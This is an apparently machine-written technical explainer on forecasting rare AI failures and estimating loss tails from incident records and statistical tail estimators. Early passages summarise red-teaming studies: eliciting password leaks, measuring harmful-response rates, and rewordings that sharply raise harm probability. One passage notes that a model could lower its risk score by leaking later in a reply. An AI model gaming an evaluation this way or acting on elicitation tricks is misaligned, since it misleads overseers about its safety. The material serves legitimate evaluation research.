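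Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error into noise from the random choice of evaluation queries, curvature in what should be a straight line, and a term for kinds of query that appear only in deployment. More careful curve-fitting cannot remove this last term if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones, so they propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and use the smaller set to forecast the highest scores in the larger one. They then fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error.

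In one experiment, a language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. An unusually effective kind of prompt made up only 0.32% of queries, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts would miss it about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 would include it about 94% of the time. Fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank about eightfold. Training the model simply to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, an agent had to avoid traps on a grid. There, fine-tuning cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the 15 from ordinary training for better performance.

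The gains on real prompts were smaller. Gentler training cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Earlier runs with stronger training had ruined the models' replies.

A model trained this way might also lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the fine-tuned model in none. This is reassuring for the password game, but they tested only the kinds of query they had trained on. A kind of query that nobody thought to include could still make the forecast too low.

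Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real user queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keeps the opening of each, and has the new model write the next response. The queries are realistic as long as people use the new model as they used the old one. But the evaluator is still counting failures directly, so the rule of three applies.

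### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. If a query produces a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will usually contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get around this with importance sampling. They sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, and then correct for the modification:

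estimated probability = (1/k) ∑ h(x) · p(x)/q(x), summed over k sampled responses x.

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the modified model give response x, and h(x) is 1 if a judge model rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If the modified model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, each occurrence of that response has a weight of 1/5,000.

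On 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. In an ordinary test, where Angell and colleagues took only the single most likely response to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 direct samples it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

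Small changes of wording had large effects on the estimated probability. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, a rewording with the same meaning raised it from about one in 7 million to one in 700. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in deployment. Angell and colleagues made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and estimates from 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the chance of a high-risk query among the rest. This was a fairly easy test, since a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single replies from models without extended reasoning.

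In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's responses to measure how often it produces an extremely long one, which wastes money and computing power, or an extremely repetitive one. To measure length, they start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses. They then make small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the new response is at least as long as the shortest among those 100. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, from which they again keep the top 100, and so on. Each round reaches responses ten times rarer.

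For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of responses started at 878 tokens (word fragments) in the first round, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The procedure took 3,700 evaluations, and that many independent random prompts would have produced only about one such response. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on about one prompt in 76.

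Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates for open-weight models against direct sampling, and the averages over five runs agreed with the sampling results. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. The estimates also do not measure how often users will see such responses, because the prompts are 40-token strings that a formula assembles from a small model's vocabulary. Using a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100.

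### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Developers usually fix the failures they find in testing, so testing may lower the failure rate as well as measure it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that finding and fixing failures one at a time might never make these cars acceptably safe. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) illustrates the argument with two hypothetical cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average.

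Suppose two self-driving cars are each tested for 1 billion miles, and each encounters a surprise about once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. It encounters each kind about ten times during testing, so with luck engineers find and fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so it encounters only about 1% of them during testing. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

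In general, a kind of surprise that occurs λ times per mile has a chance of e^(−λT) of staying hidden through T miles of testing. If engineers perfectly fix everything they find, the remaining rate is

∑ λ e^(−λT), summed over all kinds.

For the first car, this is one surprise per 22 billion miles. The two cars have the same failure rate at the start of testing but differ in how many kinds of failure make up that rate.

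An evaluator can estimate the remaining rate without knowing how many kinds of failure exist. The chance of seeing a given kind exactly once is λT e^(−λT), which is T times that kind's contribution to the sum. The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by T, therefore estimates the remaining rate. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose an AI agent fails on 50 of 200,000 test tasks, and 45 of those failures are one-offs. Fixing all 50 would lower the expected number of failures in the next 200,000 tasks only from 50 to about 45. If three recurring faults had instead caused 45 of the failures, and the other five were one-offs, the expected number would fall to about five. The estimate depends on how the evaluator groups failures into kinds, and it assumes that the fixes work and break nothing else.

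Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) also warned that if developers rerun the same tests after each fix, a system that passes is free only of the faults those tests can find. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman writes that companies spent tens of billions of dollars before they realized there were too many unusual situations to catch them all. He adds that retraining does not always fix even a known problem, and cites a report that a school district had tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Robotaxi companies now rely on remote human assistants for situations the software cannot handle. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

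How far Koopman's argument applies is uncertain. His 2018 slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his figures were illustrations, not measurements. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a formula with one or two parameters describes rare driving behaviour by both people and autonomous vehicles. If such regularities hold, engineers may be able to forecast crash rates without listing every situation. These forecasts would not lower crash rates, however, and Koopman's argument is mainly about why lowering them is hard.

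### From frequency to cost

Koopman's heavy tail consists of many rare kinds of failure, each of which could cause only a small loss. The forecasting papers also study the tails of quantities other than cost. Elicitation probabilities and repetition scores both lie between 0 and 1, so their means are always finite. Response length has no such natural limit, but Eshra and colleagues stopped each open-weight model three tokens after the target length. Their estimates therefore give the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens, but not how much longer the response would have become.

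Suppose an evaluator correctly forecasts 100 failures a year, and each costs at least $1,000. If the costs follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, the expected yearly cost is $200,000, and the chance that at least one failure in the year costs more than $1 million is about 1 in 10,000. With a tail index of 0.8, the expected yearly cost is infinite and that chance is about one in three. If the forecast is too low by a factor of six, roughly the average error of Jones and colleagues in forecasting the share of risky queries, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,700 with a tail index of 2 and nine in ten with a tail index of 0.8.

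To estimate the distribution of losses, an evaluator has to combine how often each kind of failure occurs with how severe that kind of failure is. The average cost of common failures may not apply to rare ones. If an agent often misfiles documents and very rarely deletes a database, for example, thousands of records of misfiled documents would not show how much a deletion costs.

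## Building a record of what AI incidents cost

To estimate how severe an agent's errors can be, an evaluator needs a list of past incidents and their costs. No claims history exists yet for AI agents, so the evaluator has to compile the list from news databases, court files, insurance claims and regulators' documents. Several choices made while compiling it can move the estimated tail index across 1, so it is best to make them before fitting any model.

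### Whose loss, in what unit, over what period

The same event can have different costs for different parties. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The settlement is a loss to the company, but for society as a whole most of it is a transfer to the people who receive the money. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent may count only its own losses, while a regulator would also count the harm to everyone else. The choice of whose losses to count affects the tail as well as the total, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, but the harm it does to others has no such limit.

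The unit matters less, as long as it is proportional to cost. Converting dollars to euros multiplies every loss by the same factor and leaves the tail index unchanged. Using a proxy such as the number of leaked records is riskier. If the cost of a leak grows as the number of records to the power γ, then

tail index in dollars = (tail index in records)/γ.

If the number of records has a tail index of 0.8 and cost grows as the square root of that number, the tail index of the cost in dollars is 1.6. The cost would then have a finite mean even though the number of records has an infinite one.

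The period needs a start and an end date, and all amounts should be adjusted to the prices of a single year. The evaluator should also find out how many tasks the agents performed during that period, since a list of incidents alone isn't enough to calculate how often they occur.

### One outage or 200 claims

Suppose a record contains 100 incidents that cost more than $100,000 each. One of them is an outage at an AI provider that cost 200 customers $200,000 each, or $40 million in total. The table shows what happens if the evaluator enters the outage as 200 separate claims.

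| | Outage entered once | Outage entered as 200 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses above $100,000 | 100 | 299 |
| Losses above $1 million | 16 | 15 |
| Losses above $10 million | 3 | 2 |
| Tail index from the first two rows | 0.80 | 1.30 |

Under a power law, the count falls by a factor of 10^α for each tenfold increase in size, so the index α is log₁₀(100/16) = 0.80 in the first column and log₁₀(299/15) = 1.30 in the second. Splitting the outage into 200 claims leaves the total cost unchanged but makes the tail look light enough for a finite mean. It also makes the error bars too narrow, because the claims share a single cause and are not independent observations. If the outage had instead cost 800 customers $50,000 each, all 800 claims would fall below a $100,000 tail cut-off and the outage would be missing from the tail data.

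Whether to combine the claims depends on who is assessing the risk. A customer worried about its own losses should count $200,000. The provider, an insurer covering many of its customers, or a regulator should count $40 million. Xu and colleagues list the losses of the shipping company Maersk and FedEx's subsidiary TNT separately, at $300 million each, although the same malware, NotPetya, caused both. Listing them separately is right for measuring the risk to one company, but the malware cost at least $600 million in total.

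Costs can also be spread across different types of insurance. In *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, the insurance journalist Hinton (2026) describes four scenarios from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM, each involving different policies: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. A model fault that both leaked data and produced bad outputs could therefore appear as unrelated claims. An evaluator who gives every entry both an event number and a claim number can easily add up the losses by event or by claim.

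### What the public databases hold

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the press. Members of the public and experts submit the reports, and editors review them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined it with a similar collection, AIAAIC, and found 499 incidents involving generative AI. They warn that these incidents are probably not representative in scope or frequency. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up gradually. When a report did not make clear whether any harm had occurred, Li and colleagues classified the worst case they could imagine. A record of actual costs should leave out such entries, although they are reasonable in a catalogue of possible harms.

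MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the reports in the AI Incident Database. A language model produces the ratings in two passes, which Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The model first summarizes each incident and identifies the harms, then rates their severity in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The second pass uses only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had skewed the model's ratings. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now says the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, but it still advises treating patterns in the data as indicative, partly because reporting is voluntary.

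Li and colleagues left out the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor because it gathers its entries automatically from news articles and uses a broader definition of an incident. One entry, *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* (2023), summarizes an article that discusses the crashes of 1987 and 2010. An evaluator who counted it as a 2023 incident would get the date wrong and merge two events. The monitor's entries are useful leads, but somebody has to trace each one to the event and find a cost.

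### Why ratings from 1 to 5 cannot yield a tail index

Like Wang's severity scores, the MIT ratings show how many incidents reached each level, but not how much larger the dollar losses are at one level than at another. The tail index of dollar losses depends on both the counts and these differences in size.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyse 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each category. The recorded ratings run from 0 to 5. In their main analysis, they treat 0 as no recorded harm and 1 to 5 as ordered groups. They note that the order of the ratings doesn't justify assuming they are equally spaced.

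For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. If none of the other incidents is rated 0, then 332 are rated 2 or higher. If level 5 starts at ten times the cost at which level 2 starts, the tail index is log(332/10)/log(10), or about 1.5. If it starts at 100 times that cost, the index is about 0.76. The ratings are therefore compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

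If each level had dollar boundaries, the ratings would work like the counts in the outage example, and an evaluator could estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, up to the start of level 5. But level 5 has no upper limit, so the ratings would not show whether its ten incidents cost a little more than the minimum or a thousand times more. With so few incidents at the top, a handful of mistaken ratings could also change the estimate considerably.

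Giudici and colleagues calculate the relative distance-Gini, a form of the Gini index, which is a common measure of inequality. It measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels, not how unevenly the cost is spread over the incidents, though readers could easily mistake it for a measure of the tail. If every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the index would be about 0.462. Environmental harm has the highest value of the ten categories, 0.461, because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity.

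### Lawsuits, insurance claims and regulators' records

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 paper by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson for the research organization RAND, compared 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database with 249 generative AI lawsuits from a separate database, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026). Misinformation and deepfakes made up 84% of the incidents, while 60% of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

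Neither the deepfake frauds nor the copyright settlements are a good sample of the losses a company faces when an AI agent it deploys makes a mistake. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, observes that companies deploying AI barely appear in these data yet. A tail index estimated from the two sets combined would describe that mixture, and it might have little to do with the errors of a coding or purchasing agent.

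Romanosky and Robinson also read the policy forms that insurers file with US state regulators. These forms describe what insurers will cover, not what losses have cost, but they help explain why there is so little claims data. Some insurers exclude AI losses and a few explicitly cover them, but most policies do neither. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in such "silent" policies. Claims under these policies may not be labeled as AI-related. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. As these exclusions take effect, some losses will never become paid claims.

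The insurer Allianz found the same problem in its own field. Businesses rank AI as their second-largest risk, but it is not among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data, as Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports. Allianz says that many AI losses appear as cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' claims, and that most insurers have no system for tracking them. It proposes four categories:

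- direct losses, where an AI system's output or decision does the harm;
- related losses, such as lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI;
- accelerated losses, where AI increases the scale of fraud or cyberattacks;
- dependency losses, where reliance on AI makes another failure more expensive.

The last category shows how much judgement goes into attributing a cost. In one case, an outage that AI did not cause stopped a retailer's supply chain platform. The retailer used AI on that platform for forecasting and warehouse work, so its staff had to switch to paper, which led to wrong orders and delays. Allianz attributes more of the loss to the retailer's dependence on AI than to the outage. An evaluator would include this case when studying the full cost of relying on AI, but not when studying only AI errors.

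Allianz is following AI claims worth millions of euros, and estimates that a case like a truck crash involving a driver-assistance system could cost the industry about $100 million. The FBI estimates that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025. These figures can't replace a list of individual losses. The $100 million is an estimate for a possible case, and the $893 million is a yearly total that could come from many small frauds or a few huge ones.

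Financial regulators hold cases that the public databases lack. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 algorithmic trading errors that they attributed to AI-driven systems. None appeared in the four incident databases they checked, which included the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC but not the OECD monitor. They explain that financial firms' reports of such errors are kept confidential to protect trade secrets and avoid unsettling markets.

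The finding covers only those 20 cases. The AI Incident Database does contain press reports about a computer-driven market sell-off, but even a few missing trading errors could matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues put the loss from Knight Capital's faulty trading software in 2012 at $460 million. Gupta and colleagues also analysed 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on their 20 real ones, but these add no evidence about how large real losses can be.

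### How gaps in the record bias the tail index

**Missing small losses.** Cheap errors rarely reach a newspaper, a court or an insurer. If the chance that a loss enters the record grows as the cost to the power ρ, the number of recorded losses above x falls as

x^(−(α − ρ)),

so the tail looks heavier than it is. For example, if each tenfold increase in cost doubles the chance of being recorded, ρ is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A true index of 1.2 would then look like 0.9, and a finite mean would look infinite. The usual remedy is to raise the tail cut-off to a level above which nearly every loss gets recorded. If the estimated index keeps rising as the cut-off rises, small losses are probably still missing. The excluded losses still count towards frequency, so the evaluator has to estimate their number separately, for example from the deployer's own logs.

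**Missing settlements.** Companies often settle large disputes privately, which makes large losses look rarer than they are. If each tenfold increase in cost halves the chance that a loss becomes public, a true tail index of 0.8 looks like 1.1. The direction of the error is less certain if only medium-sized settlements stay secret while the largest become public, because the record then has too few medium losses compared with large ones. An evaluator can search company accounts and regulators' announcements for the missing amounts. A case with an unknown settlement should stay in the record with a range, perhaps from the known legal costs to the sum demanded. Leaving it out treats the loss as if it never happened, while entering the full demand probably overstates it. Repeating the estimate with both ends of each range shows how much the unknown amounts affect the result.

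**Losses cut off at policy limits.** If a loss is S, the deductible is D and the limit is C, the basic insurance payment is

min(max(S − D, 0), C).

Insurance payments are capped, so treating them as full losses always makes the tail of the loss distribution look lighter and guarantees a finite mean. Xu and colleagues' default contract for a customer with $250,000 of exposed assets has a $2,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit. Losses of $300,000 and $40 million would both lead to a payment of $200,000, before further deductions. Real limits can be much higher, but CSIS reports that specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while some AI companies face lawsuits that could cost billions.

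Statisticians call a loss "censored" if it is known only to exceed some amount. The usual estimate of the tail index divides the number of losses above the cut-off by the sum of ln(loss/cut-off). Suppose there are 100 losses above $100,000, the true index is 0.8, and the policy limit is $1 million. About 84 losses are recorded in full and 16 are recorded as exactly $1 million. The sum is about 105, so the uncorrected estimate is 100/105, or 0.95. Dividing only the 84 complete losses by the same sum gives the correct 0.80. The evaluator also needs to add back deductibles and any share the customer paid. The correction recovers the index below the limit but provides no evidence that the same power law continues above it.

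**Reporting delay.** Large losses often take longer to settle than small ones, so records of recent years contain too few large ones. In the record of 100 incidents above, suppose half of the 16 losses above $1 million are not yet recorded. The record then holds 92 losses above $100,000 and 8 above $1 million, which gives an index of log₁₀(92/8), or 1.06, instead of 0.80. The problem is worse when incidents are becoming more common. The MIT counts that Hinton cites rose from 179 incidents in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, so nearly half of the incidents from those three years are from 2025.

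Evaluators can restrict the estimate to years in which most cases have closed, or enter open cases as censored at the amount paid so far. They can also study how much older cases grew between the first report and the final settlement, and adjust recent ones accordingly. None of these methods handles what Romanosky and Robinson call a legal shock, in which a court ruling suddenly makes an existing practice costly for many companies. Before the ruling, the record may contain no losses from the practice.

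**Changing technology.** Old incidents come from weaker systems with different permissions. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability, and that incidents are becoming more severe as a result. If so, pooling old and new incidents makes today's tail look too light. Suppose that 90 of the 100 incidents come from older systems with a tail index of 1.5 and 10 come from newer ones with an index of 0.8. Only about 4.4 incidents would cost more than $1 million, and the pooled index would be about 1.35. If developers have since fixed the faults behind the largest old losses, pooling instead makes today's tail look too heavy.

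A general rise in costs is easier to handle because it changes the scale of losses but not the index. This would happen if newer systems caused losses five times as large at every level of probability. To tell a change in scale from a change in the index, the evaluator should record the model version, the agent's permissions and the value of the assets it could reach, and compare estimates across periods. Splitting the data by period leaves fewer incidents for each estimate, so the uncertainty grows. Xu and colleagues recommend that insurers reassess a policy after a major model upgrade, because an upgrade can change the failure rate substantially. Adjusting old data cannot make up for the lack of loss data from a kind of deployment that has never been tried.

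### Severities borrowed from cyber and software incidents

Without a record of what AI incidents cost, Xu and colleagues check the scale of their assumed losses against the costs of 31 public events. Most of these events are cyber or software incidents, and the cost figures measure quite different things.

| Event | Amount | What the amount measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada chatbot's wrong fare advice, 2024 | $812 | Remedy for the customer |
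| Fake legal citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | $5,000 | Court sanction |
| Knight Capital's trading error, 2012 | $460 million | Trading loss |
| Delta's disruption after a faulty CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $500 million | The airline's own figure, which is in dispute |
| Equifax data breach, 2017 | $575 million | Settlement |
| Change Healthcare cyberattack, 2024 | $2.3 billion | The company's projection |

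Xu and colleagues say that these events are not AI-agent insurance claims and are not used as frequency data. They present the events as evidence that the assumed severities are plausible in scale. The events would also be a poor basis for estimating a tail index, because Xu and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of costs, and a different selection could have produced almost any index.

A second source, the VERIS Community Database of cyber incidents, provides a check on whether the categories of loss are broad enough. All but one of its 10,037 validated incidents fit at least one category. This shows that the categories cover most kinds of cyber loss, but it doesn't show how often AI agents cause each kind or how much each costs.

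To price a particular job, Xu and colleagues score the agent's actions by how irreversible they are, how much they affect, and three other features. They turn the score into a probability of failure and multiply it by an assumed loss. In one example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then updates a live customer database without a trial run. The score, which is based on the record of the agent's actions, gives a failure probability of 22.1%. Multiplying that by a hypothetical loss of $29,200 gives an expected loss of $6,453.

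For financial work, Xu and colleagues assume a lognormal distribution with a mean of about $501,000. They call Knight Capital an anchor for the upper tail, but under this distribution a loss that large would occur only about once in 17 million claims. They also repeated their analysis 500 times with altered assumptions, including different severities. Because they kept each change within fixed bounds, these tests could not show what would happen if the tail followed a power law with an infinite mean. They describe their results as evidence about which pricing and control policies work better, "not final actuarial rates". Loss records from cyber incidents and other industries can support tail estimates, but only when they include far more than a few chosen cases.

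### Proposals for a better record

CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology run a two-track database of AI incidents, modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers use that system to report incidents and near misses, usually without fear of punishment. CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers cannot set prices without data on frequency and severity. Near-miss reports would help most with estimating frequency, since a near miss has no loss to record. To estimate the tail, the database would also need to record actual costs and update them as cases settle.

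Gupta and colleagues propose a database for finance in which only regulators submit reports. To protect firms, it would give trading volumes and price movements as percentages and leave out dates. The reports might reveal patterns of market manipulation, but they could not be used to estimate a tail index for costs, because a 5% price movement can cost thousands of dollars in one market and billions in another. Without dates, it would also be hard to tell whether ten reports describe ten failures or one. Regulators could instead link related reports privately and publish only the yearly number of events above fixed dollar amounts. Those counts would give an exceedance curve without identifying any firm, as long as regulators combined the highest levels whenever they contained only one or two events.

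## Estimating the tail index and its uncertainty

Once an evaluator has a list of incident costs, estimating the tail index takes six steps:

1. Plot the exceedance curve on logarithmic axes.
2. Choose a tail cut-off.
3. Estimate the tail index from the losses above it.
4. Repeat the estimate with other cut-offs.
5. Compare the power law with rival distributions.
6. Report the index with an interval.

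The third step takes a few minutes. The others take judgement, because a few dozen large losses usually fit several quite different tails.

### Plotting the exceedance curve

To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the losses and plots, for each one, the share of losses at least as large. For a power law with index α, the logarithm of that share is a constant minus α times the logarithm of the loss, so on logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −α. Real curves often bend before they straighten, and the point where the straight line begins is a first guess at the tail cut-off. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026) gives the example of a distribution that is exponential up to 900 and a power law with index 1.5 above that.

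A plot that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three curves looked roughly straight. They also showed that fitting a line to a histogram can give a badly wrong tail index. For 10,000 values with a true tail index of 1.5, a line fitted to a histogram with equal bins gave 0.39, which would imply an infinite mean. A line fitted to the exceedance curve gave 1.49.

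### The Hill estimator on ten losses

The most common estimate is the Hill estimator, which the previous section used to correct for policy limits. With k losses above a tail cut-off u, it is

α̂ = k / ∑ ln(xᵢ/u).

It works because, under a power law, ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average of these logarithms therefore estimates 1/α. Suppose ten losses exceed a cut-off of $100,000. (The last column is for the regression below.)

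| Rank | Loss | ln(loss/$100,000) | ln(rank − ½) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3,200,000 | 3.47 | −0.69 |
| 2 | $1,100,000 | 2.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | $410,000 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| 4 | $340,000 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | $290,000 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 6 | $180,000 | 0.59 | 1.70 |
| 7 | $155,000 | 0.44 | 1.87 |
| 8 | $150,000 | 0.41 | 2.01 |
| 9 | $115,000 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 10 | $104,000 | 0.04 | 2.25 |

The third column adds up to about 11.2, so the estimate is 10/11.2, or 0.89. The standard error is about α̂/√k, or 0.28.

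The logarithms keep one loss from dominating the estimate. If the largest loss had been $32 million instead of $3.2 million, the average loss would have risen from $604,000 to $3.5 million, but the estimated index would have fallen only from 0.89 to 0.74.

In small samples, the Hill estimate of α is too high by a factor of k/(k − 1) on average, or 11% with ten losses, which biases the result towards a finite mean. Some versions correct for this, and some use the smallest loss in the tail as the cut-off. On these ten losses, the variants range from about 0.81 to 0.93, so evaluators should report which one they used.

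More seriously, the Hill estimator returns a positive tail index for any data, even losses with a firm upper limit. The estimate also changes when the same amount is added to or subtracted from every loss. If the evaluator forgot to add back a $50,000 deductible, every loss and the cut-off would be $50,000 lower, and the estimate would drop from 0.89 to 0.66.

### Rank-size regression

Another method fits a straight line to the logarithms of rank and size. The obvious version uses the rank itself, but Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, proved that subtracting one half from the rank removes most of the small-sample bias:

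ln(rank − ½) = a − b ln(loss).

The slope b estimates α. For the ten losses it is 0.84.

The standard error also needs correcting. Ordinary regression software assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, but sorting the losses makes neighbouring points correlated. The correct standard error is about b√(2/k), or 0.38 for these data, which gives a 95% interval of 0.10 to 1.57. The software would report a standard error of 0.03 and an interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.90, which would appear to prove that the mean is infinite.

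Gabaix and Ibragimov checked this in simulations with 50 tail observations and a true index of 1. The uncorrected regression's estimates averaged 0.924, with an average reported standard error of 0.024, but their actual standard deviation was 0.185. The corrected method's estimates averaged 1.011, with a reported standard error of 0.202, close to their actual standard deviation of 0.199. They also simulated series in which each value depended strongly on the one before. The uncorrected regression then averaged 1.37 with 50 observations, so dependence between losses can make an infinite mean look finite. Chen and Wang note that the Hill estimator is also sensitive to this kind of dependence.

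When the tail is an exact power law, the Hill estimator is more precise than the regression, which needs twice as many losses for the same standard error. However, *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (Santos and Cajueiro, 2024) showed that the Hill estimator amounts to a weighted regression that gives most weight to the smallest losses in the tail. With 10,000 observations, the smallest 20% carry about 90% of the weight, and these are the losses most likely to lie outside the power law. In simulations with the cut-off set too low, the Hill estimator was more biased than the regression. The paper recommends running both. A large gap between the two results suggests that the cut-off is too low or that the tail is not a power law.

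### The generalized Pareto fit

Software fits the generalized Pareto distribution by finding the shape ξ and the scale β that make the observed excesses over the cut-off most likely. For the ten losses, ξ is about 1.1, which gives a tail index 1/ξ of 0.91, and β is about $114,000.

This fit has two advantages over the Hill estimator. It uses only excesses, so the forgotten deductible would not change it. It can also return a ξ of zero, which means an exponential tail, or below zero, which means a bounded one. This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.66 for these data, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.2 to 2.4.

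| Method | Tail index | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hill estimator | 0.89 | 0.34 to 1.45 |
| Rank-size regression | 0.84 | 0.10 to 1.57 |
| Generalized Pareto | 0.91 | 0.42 upwards, including bounded losses |

The three estimates are close together because they come from the same ten losses, so their agreement is weak evidence about the true index. All three intervals include 1.

### Varying the tail cut-off

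A cut-off that is too low mixes ordinary losses into the tail, and one that is too high leaves few losses to estimate from. Setting it too low is usually worse. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the error in the estimates grew quickly as the cut-off fell below its true value and slowly as it rose above it.

There are several rules for choosing where the tail begins. Chen and Wang cite a rough guideline of using the largest 1% to 5% of losses. Clauset and colleagues try every possible cut-off and keep the one that minimizes the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted curves. Their method worked well with about 1,000 or more losses above the cut-off, and no public record of the costs of AI agents' errors has close to that many. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, fit one model to the whole distribution and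 use an algorithm to find where the tail begins. Their fitted model for cyber complaints to the French gendarmerie had a finite mean.

Whatever the starting point, the evaluator should plot the estimate against the cut-off, which is called a Hill plot. A flat stretch in the plot supports a power law. For the ten losses, raising the cut-off to $200,000 gives an estimate of 0.82, based on five losses, and raising it to $300,000 gives 0.97, based on four. These changes are well within the margin of error.

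A steady rise is a warning. Consider the lognormal distribution from the first section, which has the same median and 99.9% quantile as a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8, but a finite mean. With unlimited data, the Hill estimator would give the following results:

| Losses used | Hill estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Largest 10% | 0.84 |
| Largest 5% | 0.95 |
| Largest 1% | 1.17 |
| Largest 0.1% | 1.44 |

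An evaluator who looked only at the largest 5% of losses would estimate a tail index of 0.95 and wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. With enough data, the evaluator could detect the mistake by checking the largest 1%, where the estimate rises to 1.17. But with 2,000 incidents, the two estimates use only 100 and 20 losses and have standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.26, so the rise could easily be chance.

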